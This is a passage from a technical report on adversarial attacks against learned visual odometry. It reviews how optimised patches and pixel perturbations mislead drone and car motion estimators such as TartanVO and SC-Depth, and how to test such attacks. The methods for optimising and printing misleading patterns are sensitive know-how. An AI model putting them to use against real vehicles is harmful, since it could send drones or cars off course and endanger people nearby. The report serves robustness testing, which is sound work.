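# Adversarial attacks on learned visual odometry and ego-motion estimation

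## Visual odometry and what it means to attack it

Visual odometry estimates how a camera has moved by comparing successive images, without a stored map. Robots, drones and cars use it to track their position, especially where satellite positioning is weak or missing. The survey article *Tutorial: Visual odometry* traces the name to a 2004 paper by Nister, who modelled it on wheel odometry. Visual odometry adds up small shifts between images, much as wheel odometry adds up the turns of a vehicle's wheels to work out how far it has gone. The motion of the camera, or of the vehicle carrying it, is called ego-motion.

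A vehicle that steers by such an estimate goes off course when the estimate is wrong. Many current estimators contain neural networks, and an attacker can optimise an input to make a neural network err. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) placed an optimised pattern in the scene and found that it substantially increased the position error of a learned odometry system, both in rendered drone flights and in real recordings. How far that finding generalises depends on how the estimator works, so this report covers the geometry first.

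### From two frames to a trajectory

Take the corner of a window that appears in two frames. Its pixel position in the first frame fixes a ray from the camera into the scene, and the corner lies somewhere on that ray, at an unknown depth. From the second camera position the ray appears as a line across the image, and the corner must lie on this line. Which line it is depends on how the camera turned and in which direction it moved, so every matched point puts one condition on the motion:

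$$x_2^\top E\,x_1 = 0, \qquad E = [t]_\times R$$

$x_1$ and $x_2$ are the positions of the point in the two images, corrected for the focal length and centre of the camera, $R$ is the rotation, $t$ is the translation, and $[t]_\times$ is the matrix that forms the cross product with $t$. The essential matrix $E$ has five unknowns (three for the rotation, two for the direction of travel), so five good matches are enough in principle to estimate it.

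Some matches are always wrong. Geometric systems commonly deal with them by RANSAC, short for random sample consensus. The method draws a small random sample of matches, computes a motion from it, counts how many of all the matches agree with that motion within a threshold, and repeats. It keeps the motion with the most support. If a share $w$ of the matches is right and each sample holds $n$ of them, then

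$$N = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^n)}$$

draws give a probability $p$ that at least one sample contains no wrong match. With half the matches right and five to a sample, 146 draws give 99 per cent; with 30 per cent right it takes about 1,900. RANSAC relies on wrong matches disagreeing with one another. A large group of wrong matches that all fit the same false motion can outnumber the right ones.

The equation for $E$ still holds if $t$ is twice as long, so images from a single camera determine the direction of its translation but not the length. For example, a drone that moves one metre past a wall ten metres away records the same images as one that moves two metres past a wall twice as large and twice as far away. More frames do not help because, as *Scale-Consistent Monocular Fisheye Visual Odometry via Spherical Bundle Adjustment-Guided Unsupervised Depth Learning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues,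 2026) explains, all camera translations and scene points can be stretched by the same factor without changing any image position. *TartanVO* (Wang, Hu and Scherer, 2020) lists the usual ways to recover the length: objects of known size, a known camera height, or an extra sensor such as an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation.

A network can also learn the length from its training data. In KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, the camera is always at the same height above the road, and Wang and colleagues point out that a network can memorise the scale for that height. If the camera is mounted higher, the same motion shifts the road surface by fewer pixels, so the estimate is wrong even without an attacker.

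The rotation and translation between two frames make up the relative pose. An odometry system writes each one as a 4×4 matrix and multiplies them in order:

$$\delta_t^{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} R & q \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta_0^L = \delta_0^1\,\delta_1^2 \cdots \delta_{L-1}^L$$

where $q$ is the translation of one step. Each step starts from the position and heading that all earlier steps left behind, so an early heading error turns the whole path that follows, and the gap to the true path, the drift, tends to grow.

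### Four designs

Systems differ in how much of this geometry they replace with a neural network. A pose network replaces all of it. In *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth and Ego-motion Learning from Monocular Video*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2019) stack two consecutive colour images and feed them to a network that outputs the relative pose as six numbers. The system is called SC-Depth, after the later version that Bian, Zhan and colleagues (2021) published in *Unsupervised Scale-consistent Depth Learning from Video*.

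Its training needs no record of the true motion. A second network estimates the depth of every pixel, and with depth and relative pose the software can rebuild one frame out of the other; training reduces the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one. Earlier networks of this kind returned translations whose unit of length changed from one pair of frames to the next, which made a long trajectory impossible. The 2019 design therefore adds a penalty on neighbouring depth maps that disagree,

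$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{|D_b^a - D_b'|}{D_b^a + D_b'}$$

where $D_b^a$ is the depth of the second frame as the first frame and the estimated motion predict it, and $D_b'$ the depth that the network estimates for the second frame itself. Moving objects raise $D_{\text{diff}}$, and training gives such pixels less weight. That weighting plays no part once training is over. On a vehicle the pose network returns six numbers for any two images, and no later stage checks whether one part of the picture contradicts the rest.

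Such networks may not always measure motion. *Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Deep Representation for Visual Odometry* (2019) reports that pretrained pose networks still output forward motion at a fairly steady speed when their input frames were shuffled or duplicated. A duplicated frame contains no motion, so the output must have come from regularities in the driving footage. The paper promotes a rival method with explicit matching, so there was an incentive to find this weakness, but the check is fair, and a tester can easily run it on any pose network before attacking it.

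TartanVO splits the task in two. A first network computes the optical flow, the displacement of each pixel from one frame to the next, and a pose network then turns the flow into a relative pose. Wang and colleagues trained it on more than 400,000 synthetic frames from varied indoor and outdoor scenes. They gave up on absolute length and compared only the directions of the true and estimated translations, with a loss that divides each by its own length:

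$$L_p = \| u(\hat T) - u(T) \| + \|\hat R - R\|, \qquad u(v) = \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Wang and colleagues also fed the focal length and image centre to the pose network as an extra input layer. On varied simulated cameras, this cut the test error from 0.1999 to 0.0723. With a single camera it made almost no difference (0.0744 without the layer, 0.0714 with it). Because a geometric method cannot work without these values, they concluded that the network had learned something very different from the textbook algorithm. The design lets a tester inspect the flow on its own, but the pose network still takes in the whole flow field, with no step like RANSAC to filter out bad regions first.

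A third design uses networks for matching only and leaves the pose to geometry. In the system of Teed and Deng (2021), in *DROID-SLAM*, the current estimates of pose and depth predict where each pixel should reappear in a neighbouring frame. A recurrent network compares the image features around that place and outputs a correction and a confidence weight. Bundle adjustment follows, the joint refinement of poses and depths until the predicted positions agree with the corrected ones as well as they can, and the cycle repeats. Teed, Lipson and Deng (2022), in *Deep Patch Visual Odometry*, or DPVO, do the same with 64 small cut-outs per frame, taken at random places, instead of every pixel. (They call the cut-outs patches; these have nothing to do with adversarial patches.) DPVO minimises

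$$\sum_{k,j}\ \sum_{c \in \{x,y\}} w_{kj}^{c}\,\big(r_{kj}^{c} - p_{kj}^{c} - \delta_{kj}^{c}\big)^2$$

in which $r_{kj}$ is the place where the adjusted poses and depths put the centre of cut-out $k$ in frame $j$, $p_{kj}$ is its previous place, $\delta_{kj}$ the network's correction and $w_{kj}$ the confidence, each with a horizontal and a vertical part $c$.

The confidence weights take the place of RANSAC. Teed and colleagues leave the rejection of bad matches entirely to the network and credit this for the system's robustness compared with classical ones. An adversarial perturbation that raises the confidence of wrong matches would let them distort the pose and depth estimates. But bundle adjustment must find one set of poses and depths that explains all the matches together, which a pose network never has to do, so scattered errors on a small part of the image should have less influence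 on the result.

*ORB-SLAM3* (Campos, Elvira and colleagues, 2020) is the classical case. It detects distinctive corners, describes the surroundings of each with a short code (the ORB descriptor), and matches corners with similar codes. It then computes poses by minimising the distance between where a mapped point should appear and where the match was found. The front end finds and matches points, and the back end computes and refines poses. Neither uses a neural network, so an attacker has no network gradient to follow and must look for textures that mislead the matching.

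ORB-SLAM3 does more than odometry. Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) also builds a map as the camera moves and uses it to correct the trajectory. Campos and colleagues explain that most odometry systems match only against what the camera recorded in the last few seconds, so they keep drifting even when the vehicle circles in the same area. A SLAM system can recognise a place it saw much earlier and correct the path, which is called loop closure. In practice, the distinction is not sharp. DPVO discards frames that leave its sliding window, and *Deep Patch Visual SLAM* (2024) turned it into a SLAM system by adding two loop-closure mechanisms. DROID-SLAM without its global refinement is called DROID-VO and serves as an odometry system in many comparisons.

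### What is in use

Research from 2025 and 2026 tends to use designs that keep explicit geometry. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) relies on ORB-SLAM3 and calls it one of the most widely adopted SLAM algorithms. *MetricTrail* (2026), on 3D reconstruction from long videos, works with DPVO's alternation of learned matching and bundle adjustment. *Extending Deep Event Visual Odometry with Sparse Point-Cloud Export* (2026) builds on a version of DPVO for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full images.

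Accuracy explains much of this. On a set of indoor recordings, *Leveraging Consistent Spatio-Temporal Correspondence for Robust Visual Odometry* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports average position errors of 0.206 metres for TartanVO, 0.098 for DROID-VO and 0.091 for DPVO. *Salient Sparse Visual Odometry with Pose-only Supervision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) states that networks which output the pose end to end lose accuracy when conditions differ from their training data. Luo and colleagues replaced the pose network with bundle adjustment even during training, but kept a depth network as a source of scale.

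None of this establishes which systems manufacturers install in cars or drones, but it does mean that the systems attacked in published work only partly overlap with those in use. Nemcovsky and colleagues attacked TartanVO, and we cannot infer from their results how DPVO or ORB-SLAM3 would perform under attack.

### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, usually a small one, that someone has optimised to produce a large change in the output. The attacker picks an objective $\ell$, for instance the distance between the estimated and the true final position, and alters the input so that $\ell$ rises. The standard method is projected gradient descent, PGD:

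$$P_{k+1} = \Pi\big(P_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P\,\ell)\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the error, and $\Pi$ brings any value outside the permitted range back into it. The "descent" in PGD's name refers to minimisation, although the attack maximises the error. When the attacker alters a whole image, the range is typically a narrow band around the original values, so the change is hard to notice. Nemcovsky and colleagues ran 100 steps on a patch and permitted any colour value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step version of PGD.

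A patch optimised on one recorded flight may do nothing on the next. A universal patch is a single pattern chosen to maximise the total error over many trajectories, in the hope that it also works on unseen ones, so it has to be tested on trajectories that weren't used to optimise it. Nemcovsky and colleagues grouped their trajectories by starting position and held out a different group in each of ten rounds. They also report that random perturbations had little effect. Every patch test needs that control, because any large bright poster might disturb an estimator a little.

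Computing the gradient requires a model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows only the type of system, such as a flow network followed by a pose network, and can optimise against a similar model, since perturbations often transfer between models, though not reliably. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's internals and has to use a substitute model or, where the outputs are visible, repeated queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) applies FGSM and PGD in the black-box setting to the learned feature detector of a SLAM system.

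*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) points out that some attacks fit none of these labels, because they require access to the image data or the reference database but no knowledge of the model. It is therefore safer to state exactly what the attacker knew and could access.

An attacker's access matters at least as much as their knowledge. An attacker with access to the image stream can change every pixel of every frame, and change each frame differently. Most earlier attacks on models with numerical outputs worked this way, including the attack on a pose network that Nemcovsky and colleagues cite as their forerunner. An attacker who can only alter the scene has a single pattern that covers part of the view. Its size and shape in the image change as the camera approaches, and it must work from all those viewpoints and in whatever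 light there is.

A printed patch is also limited by being a fixed object. Its displacement between frames is exactly what the camera's motion should produce, so a matcher that tracks it correctly gains good evidence about that motion. The patch therefore has to make the estimator misread the displacement, whereas a screen can show false motion directly by playing a moving picture. Results for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other without testing.

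The word "adversarial" is also used for robustness tests that involve no attacker. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) runs seven SLAM systems on images with added fog, rain, camera faults and video-transport errors, and searches for the severity at which each system fails. Such tests give a useful baseline, but these degradations are not optimised against the estimator, and a system that copes with them may still fail on a small, optimised pattern.

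### Before the first test

A tester has to specify more than the product name of the estimator under test, because the loop closure setting, the camera, the network weights and, above all, the source of scale can each change the result. Nemcovsky and colleagues gave TartanVO the true length of every step, reasonably assuming that a vehicle can often estimate it from its speed. The patch could therefore falsify rotations and the direction of travel, but not the length of any single step. A system that takes its scale from a depth network doesn't have that protection.

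The meaning of a successful attack depends on the attacker assumed. A white-box attack on the image data shows roughly how large the error can become, but not that a poster could cause it. Testing the poster requires accounting for the scene, the viewpoints and the lighting.

Deciding what counts as a failure is the hardest of these questions, because the designs fail differently even without an attacker. In the indoor results of Zhang and colleagues, ORB-SLAM3 lost track on five of nine recordings, while TartanVO returned a trajectory for all nine. On one desk scene that both completed, ORB-SLAM3 was off by 0.017 metres and TartanVO by 0.125. A vehicle can detect that tracking is lost and stop, but it gets no such signal from a smooth trajectory that drifts slowly to one side. If a test averages position error over completed runs only, an estimator that often loses track can look accurate.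 The tester should therefore decide in advance how to count lost runs. The tester should also set how large a deviation from the clean run (the same system on the same route without the attack) counts as a failure for the vehicle in question, because half a metre may be harmless over an open field but causes a collision in a corridor.

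## Testing a patch that stays in the scene while the camera moves

Nemcovsky and colleagues needed a formula for how a flat pattern looks from any camera position so that they could find one pattern that misleads an odometry system over a whole stretch of flight. The formula had to be differentiable and fast enough to evaluate many thousands of times.

### From the pattern to the frame

A homography is the mapping between a flat surface and its image in a camera. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a paper on attacks against robot controllers that act on images and instructions, it takes the form

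$$\lambda \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $(u,v)$ is a point on the pattern, $(x,y)$ is its place in the image, $H$ is a 3×3 matrix and $\lambda$ is a factor that one divides out at the end. The division makes the farther parts of the surface smaller.

In the rendered flights of Nemcovsky and colleagues, the pattern fills a board 30 metres square. The camera starts 50 metres away, with a horizontal field of view of 80 degrees and images 640 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of about 381 pixels. If the camera faces the board squarely, the board's side edge is 15 metres from its centre and appears 381 × 15 / 50 ≈ 114 pixels from the centre of the image. After the camera flies 10 metres closer over 60 frames, the edge appears at 381 × 15 / 40 ≈ 143 pixels, a shift of about half a pixel per frame. Nearby buildings shift more,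 but on the board an error of half a pixel in the optical flow is as large as the true signal.

Light and material enter through two extra pictures of each view:

$$I^P = H(P) * (I^1 - I^0) + I^0$$

The images $I^0$ and $I^1$ differ only in the board, which is as dark as its material can look from that camera position in $I^0$ and as bright as it can look in $I^1$. $P$ holds the pattern's colour values, from 0 to 1, and the star denotes multiplication of matching pixels, one colour channel at a time.

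Suppose one pixel of the board has a red value of 0.08 in the dark picture and 0.58 in the bright one, and the pattern's red value there is 0.9. The pixel's red value in the finished frame is then 0.9 × (0.58 − 0.08) + 0.08 = 0.53. A few frames later the same spot is in shadow, with dark and bright values of 0.03 and 0.23, and the same pattern value gives 0.9 × (0.23 − 0.03) + 0.03 = 0.21. Raising the pattern value by 0.1 would change the first frame by 0.05 but the second by only 0.02, so a pattern has less influence in poor light. Where a lamp post hides the board, both pictures show the lamp post, so their difference is zero and the pattern has no effect.

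A photorealistic renderer is far too slow to run at every step of an optimisation. The formula avoids this because $I^0$, $I^1$ and $H$ do not depend on the pattern, so all the rendering can be done once in advance. For 100 flights of 60 frames, this takes 12,000 renderings, compared with 600,000 if every frame were rendered again at each of 100 optimisation steps.

The formula also assumes that image brightness increases linearly with the value in the pattern, but most cameras make this relationship nonlinear when they process a picture. It ignores the coloured light that a large board casts onto the ground and walls around it. It also doesn't blur the pattern when the camera shakes, so in a real recording a sharp pattern can appear inside a blurred frame.

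### Three measures of the damage

The quantity that Nemcovsky and colleagues report is the distance between the estimated and the true position at the end of the trajectory:

$$\ell_{VO} = \big\| q(\hat\delta_0^{L}) - q(\delta_0^{L}) \big\|$$

Here $\hat\delta_0^L$ is the chain of all $L$ relative poses that the system estimates from the frames with the patch, $\delta_0^L$ is the true chain, and $q$ extracts the translation. Both chains start from the same pose and are not aligned afterwards, so the measured error includes the full effect of an early heading error.

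For the search itself they used two smoother objectives. One adds up the position error at every point along the way, always measured from the start:

$$\ell_{RMS} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| q(\hat\delta_0^{l}) - q(\delta_0^{l}) \big\|$$

The other takes in every partial trajectory, wherever it begins, and averages over all those of the same length before it adds up the lengths:

$$\ell_{MPRMS} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{L-l+1} \sum_{i=0}^{L-l} \big\| q(\hat\delta_i^{\,i+l}) - q(\delta_i^{\,i+l}) \big\|$$

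In a flight of three steps, the motion of the first step appears in all three terms of $\ell_{RMS}$, the second in two and the third in only one. In $\ell_{MPRMS}$, the three steps have total weights of about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.8. A rendered flight of 60 frames has 59 steps, so the first step appears in 59 terms of $\ell_{RMS}$ and the last in one.

On the rendered flights, $\ell_{RMS}$ gave the strongest patches for routes that the optimisation had used. On unseen routes $\ell_{MPRMS}$ did better, and the same was true of the drone recordings. Nemcovsky and colleagues had expected this, because $\ell_{MPRMS}$ also covers stretches that contribute little to the error of the full trajectory. The weights suggest a more specific reason. A pattern can score well on $\ell_{RMS}$ by causing one large heading error in the first few frames, because that error shifts every later position sideways. Such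 a pattern depends on how the board looks from one particular starting point. In $\ell_{MPRMS}$, the stretches that begin later start with a correct heading, and earlier errors add nothing to them. The pattern therefore has to mislead the system from viewpoints all along the route. A new route is more likely to contain some of those viewpoints than to repeat the old starting point.

### The search

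The search uses PGD to optimise a single pattern, starting from random colour values. At each step, the program inserts the current pattern into all frames of a trajectory, runs the odometry system, computes the objective and backpropagates its gradient through the pose chain, the network and the image formula to the pattern. It then updates the pattern, measures the damage the new version causes and saves a copy if it is the best so far. After 100 steps, it returns the best copy, which may not be the last version.

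For a universal patch, the program sums the gradients from all training trajectories before each step. It uses only the sign of the sum, so each pixel value moves in the direction that strengthens the attack on the trajectories that dominate the sum, even if this weakens it on others. The program uses a separate group of trajectories to choose which version of the patch to keep and another group to test it. With ten groups of ten rendered flights, each round trains on 80 flights, selects on ten and tests on ten.

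*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* classifies the attack as white-box because its gradients come from the attacked network. Nemcovsky and colleagues ran the attack only on TartanVO and did not try the finished patches on a second odometry system.

### The flights

The rendered flights take place in a city scene in the 3D program Blender. Nemcovsky and colleagues chose a city because satellite reception is poor between buildings and a drone there relies more on its camera. The board is on the side of a building, like a very large advertisement. Ten flights start from each of ten points and approach the board at 5 metres per second for nearly 10 metres, turning slowly at a constant rate. The starting points form a ring around the line straight out from the board. The stated angle of 10 degrees at 50 metres implies that the ring has a radius of about 9 metres and that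 neighbouring starts are a little over 5 metres apart.

The real images came from a DJI Tello, a small drone flown in an indoor arena where motion-capture cameras recorded its true position. Each of the 48 trajectories had 45 frames and began 7.2 metres from a flat screen at the edge of the arena. Their average length was 1.56 metres. Four ArUco markers, printed black-and-white squares that software can locate precisely, showed where on the screen the patch belonged.

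According to the supplement, Nemcovsky and colleagues computed the homography from the markers. They also used the markers' black and white areas to gauge roughly how dark and how bright a print on the same material would look in that light. For each frame, they estimated these two limits from the pixel values of the patch area and multiplied the result by the lightness of the original picture to keep its uneven lighting. The software then inserted the optimised pattern into the recorded frames. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes a flight in front of a printed copy. The errors for a black board, a white board, random patterns and every optimised pattern all came from the same 48 recordings, which also suggests that no printed copy was tested.

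Nemcovsky and colleagues used real markers and a real drone, with its vibrations and camera noise, but did not print the patch. Their test therefore left out the effects of ink, paper, reflections and the blur of the pattern itself. The word "physical" in their title, and some later summaries, can easily suggest that the patch was printed. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), for instance, describes their work as "simulation and real-world experiments" with patches placed at fixed positions using ArUco markers. Nemcovsky and colleagues also discarded recordings in which the camera pose or the patch coordinates were incomplete. Software tends to lose markers in blurred or slanted views, so the remaining flights probably show the patch under better conditions than a drone would usually meet.

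### How far the estimates went off

The table shows the best result from Nemcovsky and colleagues for each test. "Coverage" is the average share of the image that the patch takes up, and the last column is the error divided by the clean run's error.

| Flights | Patch optimised on | Coverage | Position error, share of distance | Multiple of clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, 30 m patch | the one trajectory tested | 22.2% | 103% | 3.99 |
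| Rendered, 30 m patch | all trajectories, tested on the same ones | 22.2% | 80% | 3.11 |
| Rendered, 30 m patch | other trajectories | 22.2% | 61% | 2.37 |
| Rendered, 22.5 m patch | other trajectories | 10.2% | 48% | 1.84 |
| Rendered, 18.75 m patch | other trajectories | 7.5% | 31% | 1.20 |
| Drone recordings | the one trajectory tested | 8.8% | 34% | 2.31 |
| Drone recordings | all trajectories, tested on the same ones | 8.8% | 22% | 1.50 |
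| Drone recordings | other trajectories | 8.8% | 19% | 1.28 |

The error can exceed the distance flown even though TartanVO received the true length of every step. The estimated path is as long as the real one, so the whole error lies in its direction. If both paths were straight, with an angle $\theta$ between them, their ends would be $2L\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, where $L$ is the distance flown. This reaches $2L$ when the estimated path runs backwards. Errors of 103, 80 and 61 per cent then correspond to angles of about 62, 47 and 36 degrees, and the clean run's error of about 26 per cent corresponds to about 15 degrees. Real paths bend, so these angles are only a rough guide to how far off to one side the estimated path headed while the drone flew towards the board.

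The patch for a single trajectory raised the error 77 percentage points above the clean error. The universal patch raised it by 54 points on its training routes and 35 on unseen ones, so about a third of its effect was specific to the training routes. The unseen routes differed only in starting a few metres away in front of the same board. The building, the light, the distance and the position of the patch stayed the same.

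With random patterns, the average error was slightly lower than in the clean run. The same was true of a plain white board and of versions of the best universal patch whose pixels Nemcovsky and colleagues had shuffled. They concluded that the pattern's structure misleads the network and that its colours alone do not. This is probably right, but two details of the controls are open to question. First, shuffling single pixels turns broad shapes into fine noise, and if the pattern has more pixels than the board occupies in the image, the camera averages much of that noise to grey. Shuffling blocks of pixels or turning the pattern upside down would keep the contrast visible. Second, the figure for random patterns is an average, whereas each optimised pattern is the best of 100 candidates. A tester should also report the result for the most harmful random pattern.

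### How much of the view the patch needs

To test smaller patches, Nemcovsky and colleagues kept the 30-metre board but shrank the pattern in its middle, leaving the margin black. They optimised a new pattern for each size. On unseen routes, the patch added 35 points to the error at 22.2 per cent coverage, 22 points at 10.2 per cent and 5 points at 7.5 per cent. The effect fell most sharply between the two smallest sizes, but that drop could come at a different size for another scene or network. Three sizes are also too few to show where the effect ends.

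The black margin may also make the figures for the two smaller patches too high for a poster of the same size on an ordinary wall. The bricks and windows around a real poster give the odometry system true evidence about the motion, which counteracts the pattern's effect, and a black margin provides less of that evidence.

Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute the weaker result on the drone recordings partly to the lower coverage, and expect that a larger patch would have had more effect. The drone result, a multiple of 1.28 at 8.8 per cent coverage, does fall between the rendered results for 7.5 and 10.2 per cent. But the stated dimensions of the drone test are inconsistent with the stated coverage. With a horizontal field of view of 82.6 degrees, an image of 640 by 448 pixels takes in an area of about 12.7 by 8.9 metres at a distance of 7.2 metres. The patch measured 1.92 by 1.24 metres and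 would fill about 2 per cent of that area, whereas the paper gives a range of 6.8 to 11.2 per cent over the flights. The same calculation for the rendered board gives 18 per cent at the start, almost exactly the published value. Cropping the drone frames would explain the gap by narrowing the field of view, but the paper mentions no crop. The discrepancy affects the comparison between the two data sets but not the drone result itself, because the software inserted the pattern where the markers were. Anyone repeating the test should count the patch pixels in the frames that reach the network.

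### What the figures can support

The weak point of the rendered test is TartanVO's clean error, which was already about 2.6 metres after 10 metres without an attack. Nemcovsky and colleagues describe the clean trajectories as plausible, but a drone could not fly safely between buildings on such an estimate, even with the true length of every step supplied. The multiple of 2.37 shows how much a patch worsens an estimator that is already doing badly. With a better estimator, the 3.5 metres that the patch added on unseen routes might stay about the same, which would make the multiple far larger. The added error might also shrink, if the tiny shifts between frames that make the clean estimate poor also make it easy to mislead. The published numbers don't show which would happen, so testers should report the added error in metres beside the multiple.

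In the drone recordings the clean error was lower, about 15 per cent of the distance. The flights were so short that the effect looks modest in absolute terms. The estimate was off by about 23 centimetres without the attack and 30 centimetres with a universal patch on unseen routes. An extra seven centimetres in a second and a half matters for a drone near a wall, but it is weak evidence for the conclusion of Nemcovsky and colleagues that such patches could push a vehicle onto a collision course. Their objective rewards error in any direction. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors* argues, about an earlier attack on a network that steers drones, that an attacker who only maximises the error has no control over the outcome and may even improve the flight. When Nemcovsky and colleagues let the estimate steer a simulated drone, the relative effect of the patch was much smaller.

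The "clean" run in these tests uses the picture $I^0$, which still contains the board, coloured black. On the rendered flights, the board is a black square 30 metres wide that fills over a fifth of the image and has almost no texture to track. This may partly explain why the clean error is so high and why white and random boards gave slightly lower errors. Relative to a random poster, the optimised patch therefore raises the error a little more than the table suggests. Its effect relative to the bare wall a drone would normally see is unknown, because Nemcovsky and colleagues report no run without the board. Such a run would be easy to add in simulation.

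The choice of figures also introduces a mild bias. Each test was run with four combinations, using either of two smooth objectives to compute the gradient and either one to select the best copy, and the paper quotes the combination that did the most damage. On unseen routes, that combination was chosen by its score on the test flights, which somewhat overstates the attack's strength. The same combination did the most damage at all three patch sizes, so the bias is unlikely to be large. It would be cleaner to choose the combination using the selection group and then run the test once.

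A 3-metre board seen from 5 metres away fills the same part of the image as a ten-storey-high board seen from 50 metres away, so size in metres matters less than it seems. However, a drone flying at 5 metres per second reaches the small board in one second, or 30 frames, and the large one in ten seconds. A small patch therefore has little time to disrupt the motion estimate, and after that only the heading error it has already caused continues to have an effect.

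None of the flights in the table includes such a pass. In each, the recording ends after the camera has covered about a fifth of the distance to the patch. The patch grows about a quarter wider in the image and stays near the middle of the view, and the drone recordings began within 8.5 degrees to either side of it. These flights do not show how the estimate behaves when the patch slides out of the frame, appears at a steep angle or comes into view halfway through a route. Only the simulated flights in which the estimate steered the drone went further. They headed for points near the board and covered 45 metres. Nemcovsky and colleagues also fixed the patch's position beforehand and suggest that optimising it could make the attack stronger, so their numbers may understate the worst case in this respect.

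The experiments show that a fixed pattern can mislead TartanVO from many viewpoints, that the pattern's structure causes the errors, and that it still has some effect when the camera takes new routes past the same spot. They do not show how a printed copy would perform.

### From inserted patches to printed ones

Later research bears on that gap, though mostly with other targets. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2023) published a short conference paper on odometry, *Universal Adversarial Attacks for Visual Odometry Systems*. Much of the later patch work concerns SLAM and classical systems. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked visual SLAM with a patch designed to go unnoticed. Other attacks use changing patterns. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori moved the content of a patch in one direction to mislead feature-based odometry in simulation. In *Evaluating the End-to-End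 Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues projected video at drones that use ORB-SLAM3.

Research on a related task supports optimising over many viewpoints. In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024) tried to hide objects from robots searching for them in a building. They optimised a patch for a television monitor from 20 viewpoints and tested it from 100 others. The detector missed the monitor in 19 per cent of views without a patch, 30 per cent with a random texture, 74 per cent with a patch optimised as a flat image, and 89 per cent with a patch optimised through a renderer from many viewpoints. Random patterns can therefore do harm, so an odometry test still needs a random-texture control despite the result for TartanVO. These experiments also took place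 in simulation, despite the words "physically realizable" in the title.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) examines how much a pattern changes between the file and the camera. Its experiments compared digital patches with printed stickers of them, viewed through a smartphone, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera. Colours and pixel values differed, which can affect whether a patch still works, and success in the digital domain did not guarantee similar performance in the physical one. The paper concludes that the patch has to be optimised in front of a real camera, and uses a projector to do this. The comparison does not show that this is necessary, because a tester can build the change into the image formula instead if the change is regular enough to measure.

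*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks* takes this other approach, using the robot's own camera to photograph a printed colour chart. A third-order polynomial fitted to the photograph predicts how each colour will look after printing and capture. The polynomial stays fixed during optimisation, while random brightness changes and added noise simulate varying light. Nemcovsky and colleagues had only the black and white of their markers, which are enough to fit a straight line between the darkest and brightest shades. That line can't capture mid-tones that come out too dark or a printer's shift of one colour towards another. Adding a chart would improve an odometry test with little effort, and it can go wherever the markers already are.

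Printed tests also go wrong in ways that simulated ones don't. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles seen from above, lists four defects found while building its physical test, each of which produced a believable wrong value and no error message. One was the wrong method for computing the camera pose from three markers. Another was a fault in reading the image file, which led the software to use an assumed field of view. The plan for taking the pictures took the decal size from the settings file instead of the patch itself. The fourth defect was that the marker detector, with its default settings, failed at the marker size the procedure had computed.

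The first three would distort an odometry test directly, since the homography, the coverage and the true motion all depend on the same quantities. Such a defect could have caused the mismatch in the drone data of Nemcovsky and colleagues, though a crop is the simpler explanation. On a closed site, it is sensible to film the printed patch from a few measured positions before any flight and compare the pictures with the frames that the image formula predicts. If the corners or colours don't match, the set-up is faulty, and a weak result would not show that the attack itself is weak.

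After that, the tester can fly the route with the printed patch, with a printed random pattern and with the bare wall. These flights are harder to compare than recordings with inserted patches, because software can put ten patterns into one recording without changing any other pixel, while a drone never flies the same path twice. When the expected effect is seven centimetres on a base of 23, ordinary variation between flights can easily hide the effect or be mistaken for it. Each condition therefore needs repeated flights in mixed order, with an external system such as motion capture to measure the true path. The tester can also insert the same patch into the recordings of the bare wall and compare the predicted effect with the measured one. This comparison shows how far inserted patches can be trusted in the many cases that nobody has time to print.

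## Testing networks that output the camera pose directly

An attacker who can alter the image data can change every pixel of every frame slightly, without needing a board on a wall. Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, tested such changes on SC-Depth, the pose network of Bian and colleagues. They attacked an already trained model on KITTI sequences 09 and 10, two drives of 1,591 and 1,201 images held out from training.

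### The training loss as an attack objective

To rebuild one frame from its neighbour, SC-Depth's training software uses the estimated depth and motion to work out where the point behind each pixel should appear in the neighbouring frame, and copies the colour from there. The photometric loss $L_p$ is the difference between the rebuilt frame and the real one, and the full training loss is

$$L_{\text{train}} = w_1 L_p + w_2 L_s + w_3 L_g$$

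where $L_s$ penalises depth maps that jump where the image has no edge, $L_g$ is the penalty on neighbouring depth maps that disagree, and $w_1$ to $w_3$ are fixed weights.

Training adjusts the networks to lower this loss. For their untargeted attack, which aims to cause any error, Chawla and colleagues kept the networks fixed and used PGD to change the pixels to raise the loss. The attack needs no record of the true motion. Its strength $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to a pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, so a strength of 4 allows a change of 1.6 per cent of the range, too little for a person to notice.

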